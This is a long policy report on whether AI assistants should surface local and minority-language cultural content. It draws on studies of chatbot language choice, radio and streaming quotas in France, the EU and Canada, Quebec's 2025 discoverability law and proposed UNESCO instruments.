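The students also had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, first about university life and then about local food and customs. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick and had instructions to reply in whatever language the student had just used. The share of messages in the creole or Spanish rose from 15% in the first conversation to 24% in the second. With so few students, chance could explain the rise. The rise also came entirely from the 18 students who used GPT-5.5, and the researchers had not assigned the models at random.

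Even with its instructions, the chatbot didn't always reply in the student's language. When one student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, the chatbot replied in Spanish. The student answered in English, "Speak Papiamentu!"

The preference for English has several possible causes. The chatbot opened every conversation in English, and people tend to reply in the language they are addressed in. Students may also have expected poor Papiamentu from a machine, as Bush and colleagues suspect. Those who knew AI tools best switched languages least, perhaps because experience had taught them to stick to English, or because people who are comfortable in English use AI more.

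*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) covers far more people but has less information about each. Daepp and Slaughter analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally lower than the share of the population who knew English. In Asia and Africa it tended to be higher, and African languages were almost absent.

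Languages that models handled better were also used more. Languages in which models scored below about 65% on a translated exam were rare in the logs, usually with less than a hundredth of the use of English. Above that score, use rose with performance. A simple explanation is that people write in their own language once the model is good enough at it.

The logs aren't enough to confirm that reading. Copilot's regular users in 2024 were early adopters, who in many African countries were probably better educated and more fluent in English than their neighbours. Schoolwork was the most common purpose in two-thirds of the countries, especially in poorer ones. A student whose lessons and exams are in English has reason to ask in English no matter how good the model's Yoruba is. Models have since improved a great deal, especially in their weakest languages, so the pattern may be different today.

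Some people would choose English even if assistants worked equally well in their local language. *Language Preferences and Practices in Multilingual EdTech* (2026) describes 1,270 people who signed up for the bilingual version of a remote course in English and Leb-Lango, a language of northern Uganda. Of these, 58% used only English, 32% tried both and 11% used only Leb-Lango. One learner had gone to a school where students spoke many languages and had English in common. Another had studied in English at secondary school, and a third said that English was "compulsory". Others found it awkward to switch languages on the few occasions when the course allowed it. Better AI would not remove any of these reasons, except perhaps the awkwardness of switching.

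Surveys and logs record the language people use, which depends on both their preferences and the quality of the answers in each language. Suppose 80% of bilingual users in some country write to assistants in English, and half of them do so only because the local-language answers are poor. A rule requiring good local-language answers could reduce that share to 40%. If instead all of them prefer English, the share would stay at 80%, and surfacing local content in English answers would help them more.

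Daepp and Slaughter suggest separating the two cases by treating the release of a better model as a natural experiment and checking whether use of the newly supported language rises. Bush and colleagues propose a simpler test, varying the language of the chatbot's opening message. If students in Curaçao still answered in English after a greeting in Papiamentu, habit or preference would seem a more likely explanation than politeness.

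### Do countries with low-resource languages use AI less?

Poor support for a language might also keep people from using assistants at all. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Microsoft researchers Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) compared 147 countries using the company's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI. In 2025 the share was 9.9% in countries where the dominant language is low-resource and 21.3% elsewhere.

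Most of these countries are also poorer and have less internet access, so the researchers adjusted for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population. This reduced the gap by about four-fifths, from more than 11 percentage points to 2.1. They estimate that about 12.1% of people in the low-resource countries would use AI if language were no obstacle, compared with the 10% who do. They describe this 2.1-point difference as a shortfall of roughly 20%.

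The remaining gap is plausible but not certain. Estimates from four statistical methods range from 1.7 to 2.3 points, but for two of them the margin of error just includes zero. Few countries with a well-resourced main language are as poor and poorly connected as the low-resource group, so after weighting, the comparison contained only as much information as about 21 countries would. Differences the researchers didn't adjust for, such as literacy, could account for part of the gap.

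The labels are also crude. Each country gets a single category based on its dominant language, which an AI model identified from the CIA's *World Factbook*. Benin and Ivory Coast both have French as their official language, but Benin counts as high-resource and Ivory Coast as low-resource. Misra and colleagues report similar or larger gaps with other classifications, which is somewhat reassuring.

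If poor quality were the main obstacle, the gap should shrink as models improve. Misra and colleagues found no clear change between 2024 and 2025, although models made large gains in African languages over that period. But one year is short, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of a point in either direction. People may also take time to notice that an assistant that used to fail them in Hausa now works.

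The researchers call better training data the only solution, but the gaps between companies' models in Igbo suggest that developers' effort matters too.

Comparing countries can't reveal anything about minority languages in rich ones. Inuktitut is one of the study's examples of a low-resource language, but most of its speakers live in Canada, which counts as a high-resource country.

### Whether assistants affect the survival of a language

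None of these experiments and usage records measures whether a language survives. Survival depends largely on whether parents speak the language to their children and whether the children keep using it, which takes decades to observe. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the oldest children born since then are four. Even if a later study found fewer speakers, researchers would have to separate the effect of assistants from those of schooling, migration and television.

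The closest evidence concerns which languages people use for which purposes. The students in Curaçao and Aruba speak their creole with family and friends but prefer English with AI, even though most people on their home islands speak the creole every day. If people start using assistants for homework, letters and advice, some of that writing may shift to English. The students already did much of it in Dutch, so Dutch, the former colonial language, could lose ground first.

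## What quotas did for radio, television and streaming

Governments have tried for decades to change what people hear and watch by regulating what broadcasters offer. No AI assistant has been required to surface local or minority-language content for long enough to study the effects, so these older rules provide the nearest evidence. The evidence is best for French radio, where a monitoring company logs every song on the main stations, and most limited for streaming services, which are more like assistants.

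The rules differ in what they count:

| Rule | What the regulator counts | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| French radio | Songs with lyrics, from 6:30 to 22:30 on weekdays and from 8:00 at weekends | 40% in French or a regional language, with other rates for some stations |
| Canadian radio (2025) | Popular songs on commercial stations | 35% Canadian; on French-language stations, 65% of songs with lyrics in French |
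| EU television | Airtime, leaving out news, sport, games and advertising | More than half European, where practicable |
| EU video on demand | Titles in the catalogue | 30% European, plus a duty to make them prominent |
| Canadian streaming | A service's yearly revenue in Canada | 15% for Canadian programmes, under a 2026 decision now in doubt |

### French songs and the size of the audience

France put its radio quota into law in 1994, when some stations played as little as 5% French-language songs. *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées*, by the members of parliament Provendier and Victory (2019), describes how it works. A song counts if more than half of its words are in French or a regional language, so an English song by the French duo Daft Punk does not count. Heritage stations must reach 60%, stations that promote young artists 35%,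 and stations that specialise in new music 15%. The state can require this partly because it gives private stations their frequencies for free.

The most detailed evaluation is *Strategic responses to cultural quotas* (Kyle and Niu, 2017). Kyle and Niu matched 11.5 million plays between January 2013 and April 2016 with quarter-hourly audience figures for 34 stations, which had more than 90% of the market. An average quarter hour contained 3.1 minutes of French-language music, 6.8 minutes of English-language music and 5.2 minutes of talk and advertising.

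Stations played about 1.5 minutes more French music per quarter hour when the quota applied than when it did not, and English music fell by about as much. Fun Radio, a station with a young audience, played hardly any French music outside quota hours. The quota therefore seems to have changed what stations played, even though most fell short of their required share. The regulator recorded only seven to ten violations a year and punished them mildly.

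The quota did less for what people heard. Private stations depend on advertising and lose most when listeners leave at busy times, so they have a reason to play French songs in quieter hours. When a station's audience was 2.7 times as large, it played about a tenth less French music but only 3% less English music. Suppose a station has a million listeners in its busy hours and 200,000 in an equal number of quiet ones. If it plays 30% French songs in the busy hours and 50% in the quiet ones, they fill 40% of airtime but make up only a third of what people hear (400,000 of every 1.2 million). Public stations, which depend less on advertising, favoured busy hours for French songs, so the songs reached more people than they would have if spread evenly.

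Both findings have weak points. Stations may play little French music at night because they save it for the hours that count toward the quota, in which case the 1.5-minute figure overstates the quota's effect. Kyle and Niu also use the time of day to predict audience size and assume it affects playlists in no other way, but people driving to work may want different music from people awake at midnight.

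France's national music centre now publishes figures for French music on radio that weight each play by the station's audience at the time, so songs played in quiet hours count for less (CNM, 2025).

### Ten songs on repeat

A station can meet a quota for French songs by playing a few of them over and over. The Independent reported that in 2015, ten songs made up 74% of the French music on NRJ, a large pop station, and 67% on Skyrock, a rap station.

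Perona (2011), in *Comment les quotas de diffusion radiophonique nuisent à la diversité*, explains how a quota can raise the share of domestic music on radio while reducing the number of different songs played. A station that has to cut foreign hits looks for the closest domestic substitutes, and it can play the ones it already has more often instead of finding new ones. Because airtime is limited, the repeats push out less popular kinds of music.

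Parliament responded by capping how much repeated hits could count toward the quota. In the version Mediapart described in 2015, a station's ten most-played French songs could fill at most half of its quota. Suppose a station plays 1,000 songs with lyrics in a month and needs 400 French ones. If its ten French hits take 300 plays and other French songs take 100, only 200 of the 300 count, so the station is 100 short. It can replace 100 plays of the hits with other French songs, or keep the hits and add 100 plays of other French songs, for 500 French plays in total. Stations boycotted the quotas for a day in protest, but the cap became law in 2016.

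Provendier and Victory report that, in the regulator's study of four major stations after the change, the number of different French-language titles rose by 23% to 46% and very heavy repetition of French songs almost disappeared. Across all stations, 46 of the 100 most-played songs were in French in the first half of 2019, up from 33 in 2015. The cap probably doesn't explain all of the rise in the top 100, because French rap was also booming in those years and the study had no comparison group.

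The cap doesn't cover foreign songs, so stations had a reason to ration French hits but could still play American ones as often as they liked. The top ten included two French-language artists in 2019, down from three in 2015. That difference could be chance, but the incentive is real, and some independent producers complained about it.

Stations also exploited the definitions. Some met their quotas by playing sixty French songs in a burst early in the morning, until the regulator ruled that a song counts only if it lasts at least two minutes or is played in full. A few extra French words can push a song over the 50% threshold. An artist counts as "new talent" until earning two gold records, but two established artists can count as new talent again by recording a duet. Provendier and Victory suspect this explains some unlikely duets.

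Repetition would be a serious risk with assistants too, since an assistant could meet a simple percentage quota by recommending the same two Quebec films to everyone. A limit like the French cap could help by no longer counting a title after a certain number of recommendations, but the cap's side effect suggests applying the limit to every film, not only local ones.

### Whether the rules led to more local work

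Supporters of quotas hope that guaranteed airtime will lead companies to invest in local artists. Richardson and Wilkie examined this with an economic model of listeners, stations, record companies and bands. As Kyle and Niu summarise it, a mild quota leads record companies to sign more local bands. But if the quota requires new songs, more of those bands will work in the genres where foreign music is strongest, so the extra local music may sound much like the foreign music it was meant to balance.

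The evidence from France is hard to interpret. The Local's *Trouble as France runs out of French music* (2015) reports a claim by Indés Radios, a group of independent stations, that the number of new songs in French fell by 47% between 2009 and 2014, while the quota was in force. The record industry's association replied that twice as many French-language albums came out in 2014 as in 2013. Both groups had a stake in the dispute, since the stations wanted lower quotas and the record companies wanted stricter ones.

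A language quota can also require stations to play kinds of songs that hardly exist. In 2018 only 16% of the dance tracks and 31% of the pop and rock tracks that radio stations received were in French. Provendier and Victory put the French-language share of the electronic music catalogue at about 3%. French artists in these genres mostly sing in English. Radio Latina, a Latin music station, played zouk, a Caribbean style with French-language songs, to meet its quota. Quotas also led some stations to prompt artists to record French songs in styles that had none.

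Twenty-five years after the law, the two members of parliament were still asking for a study of whether the quotas had increased production. Kyle and Niu cite a study of films from 78 countries between 2000 and 2007, which found that quotas and limits on foreign investment were associated with more varied local films. Countries that adopt quotas may already have stronger film industries or more public funding, so this comparison can't show that the quotas caused the difference. Kyle and Niu also cite a study of Brazilian cinema, which found that a quota reduced the variety of foreign films.

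There is even less evidence on whether quotas lead to low-quality filler. French programmers predicted filler when the 2016 law required more recent songs, but quality is hard to measure, and the evaluations counted plays and titles instead.

### Thirty percent of a catalogue

Radio quotas apply to a schedule, which video-on-demand services don't have, so the EU applied its rule to the catalogue. Since a 2018 reform of its audiovisual directive, which it now plans to revise, at least 30% of the titles a service offers in each member state must be European, and the service must make them prominent. Member states can also require services to invest in European productions or pay into a fund. These requirements can apply to a service based in another country if it targets the state's viewers (Iordache, Raats and Donders, *The “Netflix Tax”*, 2022).

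The percentage is easy to check, but a service can easily meet it without changing what people watch. A film counts as one title, and so does a season of a series. A service with 5,000 titles, of which 1,350 (27%) are European, can reach 30% by adding 215 European titles, which could be old and cheap, or by removing 500 others, such as American films that nobody watched.

The quota also counts British programmes as European, even after Brexit, so a service could meet it in Estonia with English-language series and no Estonian ones. ACT (2023), a trade association for commercial broadcasters, compared eight member states and found that some had set higher quotas than the EU minimum. A higher quota would not help Estonian either unless the state reserved part of it for Estonian-language works.

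The prominence duty matters more for what people watch, but it is vaguer. The directive's preamble suggests a separate section for European works, a search filter or a share of promotional banners. The drafters had in mind a display that looks the same to everyone, but a large streaming service arranges its home page differently for each viewer. It can include a row of European works on every home page and still place it so low that hardly anyone scrolls to it. *Legislating “Cultural Diversity” for Global Streamers*, a paper on the EU and Canadian rules, argues that all three tools are hard to make effective where algorithms decide what each viewer sees.

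Few researchers have measured the effects of quotas. Frontier Economics' *Stimulating screen production investment*, a study for Netflix, found limited evidence on how quotas and investment rules affect spending on television. Netflix has an interest in that conclusion, but Kyle and Niu, who had no client with such an interest, also found little empirical research on quotas.

### Canada's attempt to regulate recommendations

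Canada's rules come closest to what a duty on assistants might look like. Under the Online Streaming Act of 2023, services "shall clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages (quoted in Karadeglija 2026, *The CRTC will go ahead with Cancon rules the U.S. opposes*). The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) has to turn this into specific obligations.

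In May 2026, Canada's broadcasting regulator published a discoverability framework (CRTC, 2026) that calls for Canadian work to appear in general categories and recommendations as well as in rows labelled Canadian. An assistant that followed the same approach would sometimes include Quebec films when a teenager in Montreal asked for five good films, even if the request didn't mention Quebec.

The framework sets no percentages because the CRTC judged standard targets "premature". It found no widely accepted way to measure how visible content is on a platform, and services don't all use the same definition of a Canadian programme. Each service is to measure how much Canadian work it shows and how much of it people watch, then agree on its own commitments. The first general review will come after three years of measurement and reporting. In August the CRTC was still settling the dates of its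 proceedings, so results are unlikely before 2030.

In a companion decision, CRTC (2026) also required streaming services with at least C$25 million a year in Canadian revenue to spend 15% of it on Canadian programmes. The largest services must spend at least 30% of that money on French-language work. A service with C$1 billion in Canadian revenue would owe C$150 million, including at least C$45 million for programmes in French. Private Canadian broadcasters would owe 25%, less than the 30% to 45% they owed before.

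The 15% spending rule soon ran into trouble. CP24's *CRTC triples streamers financial contributions to Canadian content* (2026) reports that an earlier 5% requirement had not yet raised any money because several companies were fighting it in court. The American ambassador called on the government to rescind the 15% rule. Within two weeks, the government had told the CRTC to change course and promised C$600 million of public money instead, according to *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions* (Karadeglija, 2026). CP24's *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026) reports that by November the government had budgeted the money for only one year, and the culture minister was again promising strict minimums for streaming companies.

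The visibility rules have survived so far. Canada cited American demands about the visibility of Canadian content as one reason for breaking off trade talks over the summer, although the US trade representative said the dispute was about payments. This kind of pressure has worked before. In 2006, South Korea halved the number of days on which cinemas had to show Korean films, while negotiating a trade agreement with the United States. The leading assistants are also mostly American, so a small country that regulates them should expect the same objection.

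### Listening without a quota

Radio quotas don't apply to music streaming services, where people can choose from almost everything, so streaming gives some idea of how local music does when the law doesn't guarantee it airtime. Some fear that American music will take over, while others hope that cheap distribution will let artists from small countries find listeners.

Research on the period before streaming gave some hope for local music. Ferreira and Waldfogel (2013), whose study Kyle and Niu discuss, looked at trade in popular music among 22 countries and found a strong home bias, with local music outweighing imports. Quotas may have contributed to this bias, so the finding doesn't show how local music would do without them.

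The more recent *Study on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content* (Clarke, Vroonhof and colleagues, 2026), commissioned by the European Commission, found that 38% of songs in top streaming charts were European. Domestic artists accounted for 24% and artists from other EU countries for 14%, although the streaming services had no quota to meet. Streaming has not wiped out local music, but charts include only hits. They don't show how lesser-known local artists are doing on services where nearly 80 million of the 184 million tracks had fewer than ten streams in 2023.

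EU titles typically made up less than 10% of the most popular books on platforms aimed at a worldwide audience. They did much better on local platforms and on the national storefronts of international ones, so the same company can show more or less local work depending on which storefront a customer sees. About three-quarters of book sales in Europe still take place in physical shops, so the online figures cover a small part of what Europeans read.

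Canada, which shares a border and a language with the United States, has a lower share. CAB (2025), the association of private broadcasters, puts the "natural" level of listening to Canadian music at about 10%, and lower for songs in French. It wants radio quotas of 25% for Canadian songs and 40% for French ones. If the 10% is right, half a century of quotas has not led Canadians to choose much Canadian music on their own. The broadcasters take this as a reason to relax the rules, but it could equally mean that the quotas keep Canadian songs on the air, and that without them even fewer Canadian artists might have a career.

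A music-industry witness drew that second conclusion in testimony to a parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. The witness cited Quebec data showing that people who use radio more also listen to more songs in French. Older people probably do more of both, so the link may be weak evidence of radio's influence.

Recommendation algorithms seem to reinforce existing listening habits. Clarke and colleagues describe a loop in which popular songs get more recommendations and so become more popular, which favours American and English-language music. They also found that recommender systems can detect a taste for national music in people who already listen to it, which helps fans of Quebec music but not people who have never heard any.

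In a survey by Clarke and colleagues, 62% of respondents felt that algorithms helped them discover new music, but far fewer said they came across more national, European or non-English music as a result. The survey had just over 400 participants across Europe, or about 15 per EU country if they were spread evenly, which is too few to compare countries.

The study leaves out film and television, so it can't show whether the 30% rule works. For music and books, it reports "significant data gaps". Many records don't correctly state a song's language or its artist's nationality, and countries don't share a consistent definition of a European work. In its conference slides, in ECSA's *Discoverability of Diverse European Cultural Content in the Digital Environment* (2026), the team calls for researchers to have access to platform data and tools for auditing algorithms. The study recommends exploring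 prominence rules but doesn't propose a quota for streaming services, which seems right when nobody can yet measure the starting point.

In France, the media regulator Arcom and the national music centre are studying how people discover music on older media and digital platforms. Their consultation, which closed in February 2026, also covered AI developers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Arcom and CNM closes consultation on inquiry into discovery, exhibition, and publishing* (2026).

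### What changes in a conversation

A percentage quota needs a total, such as a radio station's fixed broadcasting hours, when every listener hears the same programme, or the number of titles in a streaming catalogue. An assistant might give a million answers a day in Quebec, most of them about homework, recipes and emails. Requiring local content in 30% of them would be absurd, so a regulator would have to decide which answers the quota covers.

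The EU's television quota leaves out news, sport, games and advertising, and a rule for assistants could similarly be limited to open requests for films, music or books. If 20,000 of the million answers each recommended five films, a regulator could ask that some share of those 100,000 recommendations be local. Someone would still have to sort the conversations, and many would be hard to classify. For example, it is unclear whether a film mentioned in an essay about Hitchcock counts as a recommendation.

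Follow-up questions would make a quota on recommendations easy to game. Suppose 20% of an assistant's film recommendations must come from Quebec. The assistant could offer five American films first and include two Quebec films only when the user asks for five more. If everyone asked twice, the provider would meet the quota, but the first list, which matters most, would still have no Quebec films. Radio stations can use the same trick by playing French songs when few people are listening. France addressed this by weighting plays by audience. The equivalent for assistants would be to weight recommendations by how many people read them or act on them, which only the provider knows.

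Compliance would also be harder to check for AI assistants than for radio. Anyone with a receiver can record a broadcast, but French regulators still rarely punished stations that missed their quotas. Conversations with an assistant are private and differ between users. A regulator could send its own test questions, but the answers would not show what an assistant tells someone whose tastes it has learned over a year.

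In one respect, a rule for assistants could burden users less than a radio quota. An hour of radio has room for only so many songs, so every extra minute of French music replaced about a minute of English music. An assistant can add a sixth film to a list of five without removing an American one, and the user spends only a few more seconds reading. An answer that names a single film, or one that a speaker reads aloud, has no room for an extra film.

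France's private radio stations get free frequencies and a legal right to play any record for a set fee, and in return they accept conditions on what they play, including the quota. AI assistants have no comparable arrangement and use no public frequencies, so a government that wanted to impose quotas on them would need a different justification.

Radio listeners who dislike a song can change station, which is why economic models predict that a quota will increase airtime for local music faster than its audience. Someone who dislikes an assistant's film suggestion can ask for another even more easily. But radio listeners know that other stations are playing other songs, whereas someone who asks an assistant for one film sees only the film it picked. A rule requiring assistants to surface local content might therefore influence people more than a radio quota does, and a bad recommendation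 would be harder to notice.

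## Laws and proposals that could bind assistants

Quebec has gone furthest toward a law that could make an AI assistant surface local content. Its legislature passed a discoverability law in December 2025, but the law doesn't mention assistants and will have little effect until the government writes regulations under it. The other texts that might apply are voluntary, unfinished or limited to radio and television.

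### Quebec's right to discoverability

Quebec's Bill 109, *An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (Québec Official Publisher, 2025), received assent on 12 December 2025. It adds a right to the province's Charter of human rights and freedoms and creates a separate law to regulate platforms and devices.

The new section of the Charter gives every person a right to discoverability of, and access to, original French-language cultural content. The right exists only "to the extent and according to the standards provided for by law", so its strength depends on other legislation. The Charter's right to financial assistance for people in need has similar wording. In *Gosselin v. Quebec* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this wording does not let courts decide whether the assistance is adequate. A teenager in Montreal therefore probably couldn't sue an AI company for recommending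 only American films. Beaudoin and colleagues, who proposed the right in 2024, expect it to guide how courts read other laws and to support claims based on other Charter rights.

The law defines content as discoverable if it is available online and can easily be found among other content, "in particular by a person not searching for it". A Quebec film on a streaming service meets the first condition, but it arguably fails the second if assistants never suggest it to people who ask for a good film without having that one in mind. The definition concerns how easy a work is to find, so a film that everyone scrolls past can still be discoverable.

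The law protects the French language more than it protects content from Québec. Its preamble refers to French-language content "from Québec or elsewhere in the world", so a list of five films from Paris could satisfy it unless regulations add other criteria.

### Whether the law covers assistants

Section 2 of the law applies to services for watching video or listening to music and other audio online, and to platforms that give access to someone else's service of this kind. An assistant that answers a question with a list of titles is neither. An assistant that plays songs through a linked streaming account, as smart speakers do, arguably gives access to such a service. The law could therefore cover the same product when it plays a song but not when it recommends one.

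A third clause in section 2, which could be used to expand the law, covers platforms with services "enabling access to online cultural content determined by government regulation". This most naturally means that the government chooses kinds of content, such as books or video games, and the law then applies to platforms that give access to them. Section 20 supports this reading with its reference to "any other online content determined by government regulation".

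If the government added books to the law, an assistant that linked to an e-book or reproduced a poem would probably be enabling access to it. It is less clear that naming a novel would count. The government can define the law's terms by regulation, so it could try to define access to include recommendations. A company could object that it offers answers, not cultural content, and that a regulation can't extend the law that far. Quebec could avoid this dispute by amending the law to name assistants.

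AI appears only once in the law, in a preamble line about showcasing the uniqueness of human creativity. That line imposes no duty on anyone.

### What regulations could require

Section 20 lists what the government may regulate. If the law covered assistants, these powers could affect a request for five films in different ways:

| Power in section 20 | What it could mean for a list of five films |
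|---|---|
| Define original French-language content | Whether a film from Paris, or a Quebec film in English, counts |
| Set the amount or share of French-language content that platforms must offer | Little, since an assistant has no catalogue of its own |
| Set the same for content accessible to people with disabilities | Little, for the same reason |
| Set duties on recommendation, promotion and display | Some of the five titles might have to be French-language works |
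| Set standards for metadata, the labels that describe a work | The assistant could more easily tell which films come from Quebec |
| Make exceptions | The rule might skip small providers or certain kinds of request |

The power over recommendations matters most for assistants. It covers both original French-language works and "content available in a French version". Most Hollywood films shown in Quebec have a French soundtrack, so if a regulation set a share for French versions only, the assistant that gave the teenager five American titles might already comply. A regulation meant to help Quebec's film industry would need a separate minimum for original French-language works.

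The duty to provide data could be as useful as any quota. The minister can require platforms to supply non-personal information about the presence, discoverability and consumption of content. For an assistant, this could include how often it recommends Quebec films. The minister must report to the government at least every three years and publish the report. The public has no right to see the documents behind it, so independent researchers would have to rely on the ministry's summary.

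### Orders, fines and negotiated alternatives

The minister enforces the law mainly by ordering a company to take specific steps, after at least 15 days' notice. A company that disobeys faces an administrative penalty of C$15,000 for each day it fails to comply, or about C$5.5 million over a year.

A company prosecuted for violating an order risks a larger fine, of C$30,000 to C$300,000, and again each day is a separate offence. At the top rate for a first offence, a year of violations would cost about C$110 million. Fines double for a second offence and triple after that. A court might impose far less, but the daily counting makes the law stronger than a fine of C$15,000 suggests.

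A registered platform can also negotiate an agreement with the minister to replace particular rules with measures that achieve the law's aims at least as well. The government must approve each agreement, which can last up to four years, and a public register must list the rules that no longer apply and the measures that replace them. The law directs money received under these agreements to a cultural fund, so some companies will probably offer payment.

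As a substitute, an AI company might pay to digitise Quebec film criticism or build a better search index of Quebec sites. These measures could do more for discoverability than a fixed number of films per list. It would be hard to judge whether they were equivalent, because nobody has measured what the original rule would have achieved. Beaudoin and colleagues support the agreements but warn that they could allow weak compromises.

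### The 30% promise

The law, including the new Charter right, takes effect on dates the government chooses. When Beaudoin and colleagues reported in June 2026, the government had not yet adopted the necessary regulations. The system for registering platforms, on which several other duties depend, did not exist yet.

The figures behind the law cover young people's streaming, not their use of assistants. Children aged 2 to 11 spend 0.6% of their streaming time on Quebec platforms, twice the share among teenagers, and the committee calls this a cultural exodus. These figures help explain the pressure for a quota.

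Plante (2026), in *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes*, reported on 6 September that the Parti québécois would aim to impose 30% French-language content on large platforms. The party made the promise while campaigning for the autumn provincial election. A government could carry it out under section 20 without a new law, at least for video and music services.

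Thirty percent could refer to the titles a platform offers, the titles it recommends or the time people spend watching. Section 20 clearly allows a required share of the titles offered. It also allows duties on recommendation, but it doesn't mention a share of viewing, which depends on what people choose. If an assistant lists five films, 30% is one and a half films, so the rule would have to apply to an average over many answers.

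### Indigenous works

The law exempts platforms whose main purpose is to offer Indigenous content, meaning content for Indigenous communities in an Indigenous language or another language they understand. So an Innu streaming service would not have to offer a certain share of French-language works.

This exemption protects such services, but it doesn't require anyone else to show Indigenous works. Under a French-language quota, a song in Innu would count the same as a song in English, so ChatGPT and Netflix would gain nothing by showing the Innu song. A rule that reserved two places in every list for French-language works could even leave fewer places for Indigenous ones. France avoids part of this problem by counting songs in regional languages toward its radio quota.

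In 2024, Beaudoin and colleagues recommended that Quebec agree on an Indigenous part of its strategy with First Nations and Inuit. Two years later, they found little sign that the government had begun a structured process. They now want the monitoring system to track Indigenous works from the start, because otherwise there will be no figures to base a policy on. They also point out that language is a poor test for many of these works, which often mix languages and have ties to a territory.

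### What the advisory committee recommends for assistants

In the committee's report, Beaudoin and colleagues expect conversational tools to become unavoidable intermediaries between people and culture. They ask how Quebec could then guarantee the discoverability of its works, and warn that a strategy built mainly on discoverability could become partly obsolete.

None of the committee's 30 recommendations sets a rule for assistants, but three come close. The committee wants the government to adopt the regulations quickly, to write a strategy on culture and AI that uses its legal powers, and to make sure AI governance in Quebec and Canada takes account of culture, language and discoverability. The strategy could lead to a duty on assistants, but the committee doesn't propose one or say how an assistant should choose what to recommend.

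Some of the committee's other points would affect assistants indirectly. It supports a project by Quebec's national library and archives to build a public bank of cultural data in French and Indigenous languages, which developers could use to train AI systems. The bank would do little about works that drop out during search or post-training. The committee also wants creators to keep the right to refuse to let their works be used for training. If more creators refuse, models will learn from less Quebec material, unless developers pay for it.

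The committee prefers to introduce obligations gradually, with different rules for music, books, video and games. It also suggests setting minimal rules in sectors where the need is less urgent, partly to establish Quebec's authority to regulate them. That reasoning could apply to assistants, but a rule adopted to assert jurisdiction might be badly designed if the government still had no data on what assistants recommend.

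### The UNESCO protocol

Quebec, along with France, Brazil and others, also wants a new international treaty on digital services and AI. It would be a protocol to UNESCO's 2005 Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, which recognises states' right to protect culture within their territory. The Convention has 160 member states plus the European Union.

The idea of a protocol to the Convention comes from a group of 18 experts who worked through most of 2024. They wrote in their report that a protocol seemed necessary, especially because of the challenges posed by AI, according to the IFCCD, a federation of national coalitions that represent artists, producers and publishers. The Convention's members couldn't agree on a protocol in June 2025 and ordered a study of the legal options instead. The CDCE, the Canadian coalition, announced this as a commitment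 to advance a binding protocol, which overstates the decision.

The Convention's Intergovernmental Committee met again from 17 to 20 February 2026 and decided to recommend a protocol to the Conference of Parties, the meeting of all the Convention's members. The CDCE reported near-unanimous support, including from Canada, whose government had earlier expressed reservations. Beaudoin and colleagues explain that the Committee endorsed the option of developing a protocol. The IFCCD describes the decision as a recommendation to adopt one, but no text exists yet.

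The Conference of Parties will consider the recommendation in June 2027. If it agrees, UNESCO's General Conference, which includes all the organisation's members, must then decide whether to open negotiations. Experts would draft a text for governments to negotiate. The General Conference meets every two years, so Beaudoin and colleagues expect adoption in 2029 at the earliest. The protocol would need enough ratifications to take effect, and would bind only the states that had ratified it.

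The protocol would also bind states, not companies, so a government would still have to pass its own law before an assistant had to do anything. The United States, home to most of the leading assistants, voted against the Convention in 2005 and never joined. The protocol's main use would be to give a country like Canada a treaty to cite when another government objected to its cultural rules. That would be of limited help, because the Convention states that it does not change its members' obligations under other treaties, including trade agreements.

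### Guidelines that name conversational tools

A second UNESCO text could be ready sooner. The Convention's members are revising its 2017 operational guidelines for the digital environment to take account of generative AI. IFCCD's *Proposed Revision of the Operational Guidelines for the Implementation of the Convention* comments on the draft line by line. One passage of the draft asks governments to support the discoverability of national and local works on conversational tools as well as on platforms that use recommendation algorithms. That passage comes closer than Quebec's law to describing an assistant, but the guidelines are not binding.

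In February the Committee gave the members more time to review the draft, and the IFCCD expected work on it to continue in the autumn of 2026. The federation wants the passage to cover recommendation and promotion and to apply to any technology. It also wants the passage limited to original works by people, which is a sensible precaution because an assistant could otherwise meet the goal with AI-generated songs in the local language.

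Other comments by the IFCCD could work against speakers of low-resource languages. The draft encourages governments to support large language models in many languages, with good datasets for minority and Indigenous languages. The federation objects to governments helping a few powerful companies develop their models, and wants any such work to depend on the free, prior and informed consent of the communities concerned. It also wants to delete a line on the ethical use of AI for translation, dubbing and subtitling, because it sees these uses as replacing creative workers.

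The federation's demands are reasonable for the people it represents, who make their living from culture. A Hausa speaker who wants an assistant that works in Hausa may have different priorities. Consent is a strong principle for a small Indigenous community whose stories outsiders have taken, but it is hard to apply to a language with tens of millions of speakers and no single body that could consent for them.

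UNESCO already has a more general text, its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. All its member states adopted it, and its culture section includes an article on the visibility and discoverability of local content. Governments follow it voluntarily and report periodically on their progress. IFCCD's *Analytical Elements Related to a Survey on Legal Options* (2025) finds it too generic, with cultural diversity mentioned only in passing. The Recommendation predates ChatGPT by a year, so its drafters were thinking more of feeds and recommendation systems than of conversational assistants.

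### European broadcasters' requests

Since 2018, the EU's audiovisual directive has allowed but not obliged member states to require appropriate prominence for audiovisual services "of general interest". France and Germany, among others, have such rules for connected televisions. The directive doesn't mention AI assistants.

The European Commission is preparing a revision, and public broadcasters want it to cover assistants. In the speech *It's time to get prominence right*, Curran (2026), the head of the European Broadcasting Union, asks for a binding duty with real consequences for companies that ignore it. Curran wants broadcasters' apps to be among the most visible on the first screen of televisions and car dashboards, and their content to be "effectively surfaced" in search and recommendations. Curran also wants assistants to cite the content, attribute it and link back to it.

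The request for assistants is weaker than the one for search because it covers only what an assistant does with material it has already used. An assistant that answered every question about Ireland from American sites, and never opened a page from the Irish-language channel TG4, would have nothing to attribute to TG4. The request for search and recommendations would cover that case only if the law treated the assistant's choice of sources as a form of search.

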